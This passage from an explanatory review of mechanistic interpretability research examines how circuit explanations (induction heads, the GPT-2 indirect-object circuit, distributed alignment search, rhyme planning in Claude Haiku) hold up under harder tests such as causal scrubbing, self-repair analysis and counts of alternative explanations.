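| The same, but with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, but with four first-layer heads left to work normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
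| Last three tokens, with three of those heads treated as if they always attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Each part of the account looked partly right by itself, but together the parts recovered only about a third of the loss. Induction heads in this model use more of the preceding text than the original account included. For example, they may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match an earlier pair.

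The hypothesis with the highest score isn't necessarily the best. The one that recovered 91% lets four heads do whatever they normally do, so it specifies little about them. The last one specifies what three of those heads do and still recovers 86%. Pîslar and colleagues described this trade-off between faithfulness and strength.

When the Redwood researchers asked some of the people who wrote the original induction-head paper to guess the score, their guesses were roughly right at about 35%, so they evidently knew that the account was a simplification. The account had looked well supported because researchers can recognize induction heads by their attention patterns, and a head can attend to the expected token while using more information than expected to find it.

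### The name that appears only once

The best-known circuit in a real language model also came from Redwood Research. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, the indirect object. A simple algorithm can get the answer by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left.

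Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in seven groups that they believed carry out this algorithm. Three groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads, at the end of the sentence, pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John". (S stands for the subject, John.)
- Name-mover heads, also at the end, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

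The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activations with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the paths leading directly to a chosen later component. They then measured the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. In the intact model, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

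They judged the finished circuit by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should perform like the whole model when averages replace all other heads. It reached 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness:** removing any set of heads should affect the circuit and the whole model equally. This held for random sets and for whole groups. But when the researchers searched for sets that would break the circuit, they found some for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.
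- **Minimality:** each head should make a difference, at least once certain other heads are gone. Every head did, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

They also scored a simpler circuit, without the heads that step in after an ablation or those that lower the right name's logit. Its logit difference was about 97% of the whole model's, a gap of at most 0.1, which made it more faithful than the full circuit. But the completeness test revealed gaps in the simpler circuit more easily, even with random sets of heads.

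### Heads that start working after an ablation

Wang and colleagues found the missing heads by accident. To check that they had found all the name movers, they removed every one they knew of at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally contributed little to the answer, were now raising the right name's logit. The team named the eight strongest backup name movers. Four of them closely resembled name movers before the removal, and the other four behaved in various ways.

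Ablation can understate a component's importance when the component has a backup. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference, the rest of the network adds 0.5, and a backup head adds 2.8 only when the main head is ablated. Ablating the main head then lowers the logit difference only from 3.5 to 3.3, even though the head was contributing 3.

| Heads removed | Main head adds | Backup head adds | Rest adds | Logit difference |
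|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Main head | 0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Backup head | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing both the main head and its backup lowers the logit difference by 86%, but removing only the main head lowers it by 6%, and removing only the backup does nothing. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much. The main head supplied 3 of the original logit difference of 3.5, so ablating it alone understated its contribution by a factor of 15.

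The ablation result is correct in that the network loses only 0.2 without the main head. But ablation measures how the network performs without the head. To learn how the intact network produces its answer, a researcher needs the head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the answer's logit, 3 in this example.

The example also explains why the simpler circuit was so faithful. The main heads still run during a faithfulness test, so the backups aren't needed, and omitting them doesn't reduce the measured faithfulness.

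### Self-repair beyond one task

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

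"The Hydra Effect" used prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention layer at a time. In one example, when layer 18 was removed, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. The late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, but they lowered it less when an important attention layer was removed.

McGrath and colleagues expected that ablating a layer would do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect alone, because ablation also disturbs every later layer that depends on that layer. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage.

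*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on selected prompts. It defined self-repair as the damage expected from losing a head's direct effect minus the damage that occurs when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The paper found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, mostly for heads in later layers.

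The repair after ablation was usually partial and very uneven. For the same head, it could be almost nothing on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, where the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct ablation results by assuming that a fixed share of every loss, say 70%, gets repaired.

Part of the self-repair happens without any other component taking over the removed head's job. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to its size. If the head's output pointed in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shrinks the stream and therefore the divisor, which makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor falls by 2%. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and the smaller divisor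 raises that to about 14.8, so the logit falls by only about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

The effect also depends on the ablation method. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, the divisor fell on 91% of the relevant tokens when researchers replaced the head's output with its output on random text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. Setting another head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing to it.

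### One circuit with several scores

The choice of replacement also affected findings about the indirect-object circuit. In an early version of the work, the team ablated the duplicate-token heads by substituting their average over sentences of the same kind, and the model's performance barely dropped. Those sentences all repeat a name, so the average still carried the information that some name was repeated, and the heads appeared unimportant. Wang and colleagues then averaged over sentences with three different names, which removes that information.

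After the paper, Variengien applied causal scrubbing to the same circuit. The table compares the results with the earlier scores.

| Test | Share of the model's logit difference |
|---|---|
| Keep the simpler circuit and replace other heads with averages | 97% |
| Keep the full circuit and replace other heads with averages | 87% |
| Causal scrubbing, with all MLP layers allowed along the circuit's paths | 50% |
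| Causal scrubbing, with only direct connections between heads inside the circuit | 22% |

Variengien gives two reasons for the gap between 87% and 50%. Replacing activations with those from another random sentence does more damage than replacing them with an average, and causal scrubbing tests the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves. When averages replace the heads outside the circuit, a name mover can still receive useful information from a head in the circuit through a route that isn't in the diagram, whereas causal scrubbing cuts that route.

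The scores for individual sentences had a standard deviation of 57 percentage points around the 50% average, so the scrubbed model probably preferred the wrong name in a fair number of them. With 100 sentences, the uncertainty in the average is about 6 points, too little to explain the gap. Variengien concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small descriptions of how the model does the task, but that many other paths matter and nobody has a short description of them.

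The faithfulness score also compares averages, which can hide errors on individual sentences. Suppose the whole model favours the right name by 6 in one sentence and by 1 in another, while the circuit favours it by 1 and then by 6. Both average 3.5, so the circuit gets a perfect score despite being off by 5 on each sentence. One researcher who later reviewed the work judged that the circuit doesn't hold up well when the differences are measured sentence by sentence.

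The choice of metric also determines which behavior a circuit explains. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task, reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such sentences right, compared with 99.3% in the original paper. The lower figure probably counts a sentence as right only if the correct name is the model's top prediction among all tokens, whereas the original compared just two names. The correct name's average probability was only 49%. The circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John much better than it explains why the model predicts a name at all.

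These disagreements don't show which method is correct. Li and Janson (*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, 2024) propose choosing the replacement value by optimization instead of using zeros, averages or random examples, and report that this identifies the components involved in recalling facts better than earlier methods. But a circuit's score means little without the method used to compute it, and two circuits are comparable only if researchers scored them in the same way.

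### Would a second search find the same circuit?

Backups also make the search for a circuit unstable. In the invented example, a circuit with the main head but not the backup scores 100%, and replacing the main head with the backup lowers the score to 94%. Two searches with slightly different data or settings could therefore return different circuits that both look faithful.

*ScrubID*, an undated manuscript on a personal website, proposes three measures of this problem: how consistent the circuits are across repeated searches, how much equally faithful circuits can disagree, and how often a component is necessary in one such circuit but not in another. It applies them to several tasks, including the indirect-object task and induction. These measures could show that a circuit is one of several equally good candidates, which a single faithfulness score can't.

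*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses statistical tests to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of the six published circuits it examined, two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model. Those two circuits included unnecessary parts, an error that a faithfulness score doesn't penalize.

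### Accounts that held up under harder tests

Some accounts held up reasonably well under these tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that a published circuit for completing code documentation passed its test for unnecessary parts. The improved bracket hypothesis had a loss of 0.30, clearly better than the constant guess at 0.573, so the two tests describe something real about that network. The original account of induction recovered only 35% of the loss, but the refinements kept its central idea, that the head looks for what followed the current token last time, and added to the information the head uses to find it.

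The indirect-object circuit passed one test that could easily have gone the other way. Once the duplicate-token heads and some induction heads have detected the second "John", they could pass on either the name or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the first "John" was in a different position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on a position, which the simple three-step algorithm doesn't suggest.

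The account held that the model finds the right name by discarding repeated ones, so it also predicted that the model would make more errors when both names were repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. This raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

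The prediction got the direction right, but the model still preferred Mary in about three quarters of the sentences. An algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output, so GPT-2 small must have some other way of telling the two names apart. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their analysis of the original task didn't cover.

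## Can intervention experiments single out one algorithm?

Better inputs can separate many rival accounts. In the adding network, a swap from (5,3,8) could not distinguish S from T, but a swap from (5,3,6) could. Some ambiguity remains however carefully researchers choose their inputs, partly because of how they search for where a network stores a variable.

### Searching for a variable

In the adding example, we assumed we knew where to make the swap, but real networks seldom store a variable in a single neuron. Suppose one neuron holds s+d and another holds s−d, and we want to swap only s. Replacing either neuron's activity changes both s and d. If we instead replace the average of the two activities and keep their difference fixed, s changes and d stays the same.

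Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. Geiger and others introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The researcher picks a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as a+b, a site in the network, and the number of directions to swap.
2. DAS rotates the site's activations, which describes the same numbers along new axes.
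3. It replaces the chosen coordinates of a base input's activations with those from a source input, rotates back, and lets the later layers run.
4. It compares the output with the algorithm's prediction for that swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the mismatch.
5. After training on many pairs, the researcher measures on new pairs how often the output matches.

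A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many directions each variable needs. Both versions use rotations, so they can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions.

The 2023 experiments found perfect alignments for two yes-or-no variables: whether two items are equal, and whether one word entails another. However, the directions that carried the entailment answer could be split further into representations of the individual words. The equality variable did not split in this way. A perfect score was therefore not enough to show whether a site represented the relation or the individual words.

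### Waking a dormant direction

DAS adjusts a swap until it changes the output as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can succeed with a direction the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example has one input x and three hidden neurons, whose activities are x, 0 and x. The first neuron doesn't affect the output, which is twice the second activity plus the third, so the network returns x.

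The first neuron is disconnected, since it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, since it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal from input to output. The table shows what happens if the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What we swap | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
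| Neuron 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The diagonal between neurons 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

We can plot the last row with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. The base is at (1,0) and the source is at (5,0). The source is about 2.8 units further out than the base, measured along the 45° diagonal. The swap moves the base that distance along the diagonal, to (3,2). The 3 doesn't affect the output, but the network doubles the 2, a value neuron 2 never has on any input, and this adds 4 to the output. From the output alone, the network appears to store x along the diagonal.

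Language models have many directions that could form such pairs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activation space have no effect on anything later in the model. If information about a variable reaches the layer, activations along some of those directions will probably vary with it, and DAS can combine one of them with a dormant direction.

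### The evidence from GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the task with Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name-mover heads use that information. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the repeated name's position in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

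They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference. A reduction of 0% means the swap had no average effect, and a reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. They also counted the swaps that changed the model's answer to the wrong name.

| What the team swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
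| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If the MLP layer carried the position, swapping the whole layer should have moved the answer the same way as swapping a single direction within it, but it moved the answer slightly the other way. Removing the part of that direction that later layers can't read also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The team tested all the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so overfitting to the training sentences doesn't explain the results.

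In another experiment, researchers replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices. They could still find a direction in the layer that strongly affected the answer, and the effect was even larger than before. Random weights can't contain a learned representation of the position, so a successful swap in a trained MLP layer is weak evidence that the layer learned one.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports that swapping an MLP activation's component along one direction with its value from another prompt could make GPT-2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while swapping the whole activation had a negligible effect. This could explain why ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The edit can use a dormant direction, which is normally inactive but affects the output when activated.

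### Illusion or discovery?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied permutation networks) reproduced the main scores, with 70% of answers changed in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, but disagreed with Makelov et al. about what the scores mean.

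In their view, 4% on a task that GPT-2 small gets right more than 90% of the time means that DAS found nothing, so there was no illusion to explain. They also criticized the logit measure. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure gives a 50% success although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components. A single component that reliably removes half of the logit difference therefore matters, and three of them together would change the answer.

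The criticism of the fact experiment is stronger because the researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that makes the model return the source's answer is consistent with an uninteresting algorithm, like the trivial model in the adding example. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on different ones.

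They also applied the check in the table to the three-neuron network. Neuron 3 does carry x, but a swap along it also has a disconnected part, because raising neuron 3 by 2 and lowering neuron 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. By their calculation, removing this part lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the check would wrongly reject neuron 3's direction.

That result depends on the length of the remaining vector. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling the remainder to length 1 would widen the gap, but it closes the gap by returning the output to 5. The false diagonal then also gives 5, because removing the disconnected part from either direction leaves the same direction. So the check can't distinguish the two in a network this small. It did distinguish such directions in GPT-2 small, but for the residual stream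 the team had to count as "disconnected" whatever three name-mover heads ignore, because no direction there is ignored by every later component.

The remaining dispute is over which description of a network is right. The three-neuron network can be described as copying x once, or as computing x − x + x, with one diagonal adding x and the opposite diagonal subtracting it. Under the second description, the swap found a real pathway whose effect another pathway normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues concede that if we rotate the hidden neurons, the false direction takes over the role of the genuine one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that an abstraction carries over to any reversible rewriting of a network's variables.

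They therefore rely on an assumption that swaps can't test, that attention heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. They argue that this is plausible because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components should contain such a pair of cancelling pathways, and it would be surprising if the model used all of them. The experiment with random weights makes this argument convincing for claims about where a trained model stores something. It matters less to someone who only wants to control the output.

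### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation is a strong restriction on how a network may store a variable, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They allow any reversible function from activations to new coordinates, which they call an alignment map. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

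- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly why. A swap combines the label for a+b from one input with the remaining coordinates of another, and the map then has to turn this combination back into activations. For every answer, some activations make the network output it. A flexible enough map can therefore do the addition itself, by sending the combination to activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts, so that the network only supplies the output.

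Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small reversible neural networks. Their main test followed the early DAS work, in which a three-layer network decides whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. With rotations, the scores for the intermediate equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested where the network had finished using them. With nonlinear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer indicated this. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained network.

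The result for language models was more extreme. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained Pythia models of all sizes. They also aligned it, less accurately, with trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The problem therefore also occurs in networks the theorem doesn't cover, since the theorem assumes a network that solves the task.

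The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training may not find it. When the researchers tested a third algorithm on the equality task, which starts by copying the first item, even their nonlinear maps scored about 50%. They suspect that the maps were too small. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the score was low, so the map didn't capture a general variable for sentence structure.

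A nonlinear map can compute a variable itself, as the nonlinear probes for Othello discs may have done. If the map is unrestricted, interventions lose their advantage over probes.

Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution. They advise using only linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise reporting how the score changes as the map becomes more complex. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, scores for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout. Linear maps therefore seem more informative, but they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have performed part of the task.

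### Every explanation of a tiny network

Ambiguity remains even without learned maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several formulas give this result, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers list 56 XOR formulas of a depth this network could implement.

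They used both common search methods. In one, they looked for circuits that compute XOR on their own, then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. In the other, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions.

| What the researchers counted in one network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
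| Consistent interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all circuits together | 45,543 |
| Perfect alignments of the two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect alignments. One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activity above 0 as "on", the neuron computes "or". If we count only 2 as "on", it computes "and". Both interpretations fit its activity perfectly, and the researcher chooses the threshold.

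As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations also rose, from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the team left out the largest circuits.

These counts exaggerate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Adding three numbers from 1 to 10 has a thousand inputs and a million pairs, so a false account has many more tests it could fail. The researchers also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, though a network might compute something twice. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations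 fell, at least up to four gates.

More data doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. The team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined its small final layers separately. They found 3,209 circuits in those layers that reproduced the layers' behaviour.

### Brackets without a visible stack

Ambiguity is also a problem for researchers who look at one component at a time. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next symbol in sequences with several types of brackets. After "[()", only the square bracket can close. A programmer would keep track with a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the latest on top. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last open bracket.

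Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the task. All the models they display predicted at least 97% of the closing brackets correctly by the paper's accuracy measure, but the models' attention patterns typically didn't match a stack.

They also proved that no such pattern is necessary. Suppose the first layer has marked each bracket with its type and depth. The second layer can then attend equally to every earlier symbol. In "[()", the contributions of "(" and ")" can cancel, which leaves the square bracket. If several brackets are still open, a later part of the network can use the marks to choose the deepest one. For this cancellation to work at every length, the ratio of attention between the two brackets in a matching pair must be the same whichever closing bracket is attending to them. Equal attention satisfies that condition, as do many patterns that look random.

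A head with a meaningless-looking pattern may be part of an exact solution, and its pattern alone can't identify that solution. The condition that matters involves both the attention weights and the first layer's outputs. Networks that came closer to meeting it handled new sequences better, and training them to meet it helped them with longer ones. Wen and colleagues direct this criticism at methods that inspect single parts, but not at work that traces how a whole circuit fits together.

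### What could narrow the choice?

Restricting alignment maps to rotations blocks the result of Sutter and colleagues but doesn't prevent the subspace illusion, because the false diagonal is an ordinary straight direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places that all the information must pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking what writes to the direction and what reads it. In the residual stream, they found a direction that the S-inhibition heads write to. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. These checks use knowledge of the circuit that DAS doesn't provide.

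Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorized their training examples, but the false direction in the MLP layer of GPT-2 small also worked on new sentences. It generalized because information about the position does reach the layer, even though later layers don't read it from there. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a related problem, that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

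Preferring simpler explanations rules out some useless ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself under the paper's definition, so faithfulness alone can't be enough. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can be used to choose among the rest. They question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments no single explanation was the simplest.

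*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes two further requirements, which can expose an uninformative circuit. A circuit should be similar across inputs for the same task, and it should differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers met only the first requirement, largely because circuits for different tasks shared most of their MLP layers. Circuits made of single neurons met only the second.

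Some researchers would accept several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this with physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison suits language models only if the alternative explanations are equivalent, and the 2026 studies differ on that. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. The studies changed different things, so they may both be right, but the second result is a problem for anyone who files a single circuit with a regulator as the explanation of a model's behaviour.

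The ambiguity may also vary between inputs. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Two accounts of a network's algorithm can predict the same output for every ordinary input, as the Clock and the Pizza do, and still make different predictions about a damaged network. So a researcher who wants to know what a network will do after someone changes it can't treat them as interchangeable.

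## Which practices exposed the mechanisms?

Most of the corrections came from several research practices used together, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison by having teams use different practices on the same networks and counting how many find the real algorithm. The evidence consists of case histories, and in most of them the later researchers had an earlier account to compare with their own findings.

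### Starting from neurons instead of concepts

Li and colleagues chose the labels black, white and empty before they looked inside Othello-GPT, and their probes could only measure how well those labels fitted. Nanda instead took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and made a second version that differed only in the last move, which changed C0 from a legal move to an illegal one. He then swapped activations between the two runs, one layer at a time, and found that a few MLP layers accounted for most of the difference. Comparing each neuron's contribution to the logit of C0 narrowed roughly 16,000 neurons to about ten. This kind of search turned up a neuron whose preferred colours flipped every turn, which suggested that the model tracks whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white.

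The core work took about 20 hours, but Nanda was an experienced researcher using software he had written himself, and he thinks he was lucky. He had earlier noticed attention heads that attended only to every second move, but missed this clue about ownership.

Researchers who start from neurons still rely on human labels, because they have to describe what each neuron does. Nanda compared some layer 4 neurons with his probe's directions for "empty", and each neuron seemed to compute whether a particular square was empty. This was odd, since the network can already tell empty squares from filled ones after its first attention layer. Only empty squares can be legal moves, so the probe, which was trained late in the network, had probably learned in part to detect which moves were about to get high logits. The neurons aligned even better with the directions that raise those moves' logits.

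The coset histograms also came from looking at single neurons. They showed the right units for the permutation networks but not how the neurons combine.

### Predictions on record

Nanda remarks that the linear representation of the Othello board can feel obvious in hindsight, and a prediction made beforehand guards against that. He reports that Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original Othello paper, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Nanda heard about this discussion afterwards, so the exact wording of the predictions is uncertain. Wattenberg later co-authored the 2023 paper that confirmed the linear account.

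The disagreement shows that the question was open among experts. Olah's prediction was useful because it gave a reason to keep looking after linear probes had failed. But it did not specify which variable to look for, and a failed search could hardly have refuted it, because a linear probe that fails with one set of labels might still succeed with another.

Writing down a prediction takes little effort, but it doesn't help if a rival account makes the same prediction. The coset account's predictions, for example, also held for networks without exact cosets. Lindsey and colleagues used a more modest safeguard when they studied Haiku. They named and grouped the features before measuring what their interventions did, so they couldn't rename a feature to suit the result.

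### Inputs that separate rivals

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, uses inputs designed to separate two accounts of how a model answers multiple-choice questions. In one account, a site in the model holds the position of the right option, and in the other it holds the option's letter. If every question labels its options A to D, the second position always means B, and the accounts make the same predictions. The benchmark therefore also includes questions with different letters, so that the predictions differ.

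| What the site holds | Answer after a swap from a question with options A to D | Answer after a swap from a question with options K to N |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | D | D |
| The position of the right option | B | B |
| The letter of the right option | B | L |

Researchers used distributed alignment search to look for the position and letter variables. On easy science questions, position swaps at each model's best layer gave the predicted answer 88% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Letter swaps did so 94% of the time in Gemma and 99% in Llama. The models therefore seem to hold both variables, usually in separable directions.

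Designing cases where rival hypotheses predict different results also exposed the three ways of looking up who loves pie, and it distinguished the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm. Such tests take little computing, but somebody has to think of the rival hypothesis first. When Li and colleagues edited Othello boards, nobody had proposed that the network tracked ownership rather than colour, so they had no reason to design a case where the two would predict different moves.

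Testing a wider range of inputs can reveal problems with a hypothesis even when nobody has proposed an alternative. Longer lists, for example, exposed gaps in the positional account of retrieval. But more inputs can't distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions on all of them. Two teams could run their permutation networks on every possible input, yet they published different algorithms.

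### A second team on the same network

Independent re-analysis corrected the Othello account, the Clock account and the first account of the permutation networks. For the permutation networks, Stander and colleagues looked for everything the matrix account required and found no evidence that the network looks up or multiplies matrices, except for the sign of a permutation.

Stander and colleagues write that it took "extensive effort" to understand why the two teams had read the same data so differently. They had every possible input, a small network and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly, advantages that nobody has with a language model. They also thank Bilal Chughtai, the lead author of the account they were disputing, for helpful discussions, and Nanda, another of its authors, for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

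A second team's account can also be incomplete, as the coset account was. Re-analysis also depends on access to the network. Later teams could check Othello-GPT and the Clock and Pizza networks because the original researchers had released them. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat its researchers' experiments on that model.

### The rhyme chosen before the line

One of those experiments overturned the researchers' own first hypothesis. They gave Haiku the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers had set out to show that the model doesn't plan ahead. They guessed that it wrote word by word and only looked for a rhyme at the end of the line, so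 they expected two parallel paths leading to "rabbit", one for making sense and one for rhyming.

Training had produced the features in Haiku's interpretable substitute, and the researchers named each one afterwards from the texts that activated it, rather than starting with a list of concepts to look for. When they traced the influences on "rabbit" backwards, important ones came from the line break, before the second line had begun. Features active on "it" led to features for the rhyming sound, which led to features for candidate words such as "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features at the line break then raised the logit of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

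Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself with several interventions:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".
- When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the line could end in "green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. The same edit had no effect at any other token.
- The word "like", which prepares the comparison with a rabbit, also depended on the "rabbit" features. Suppressing them changed the middle of the line as well as its last word.
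- In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

Few of these poems would have ended in "green" or "rabbit" without the injections, so 70% is a large effect. But one of the examples published as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the count may include near misses. The injections show only that the model can use a word placed at the line break. The evidence that it normally does so comes from the tracing and the suppression tests, which are reported mainly for the rabbit poem.

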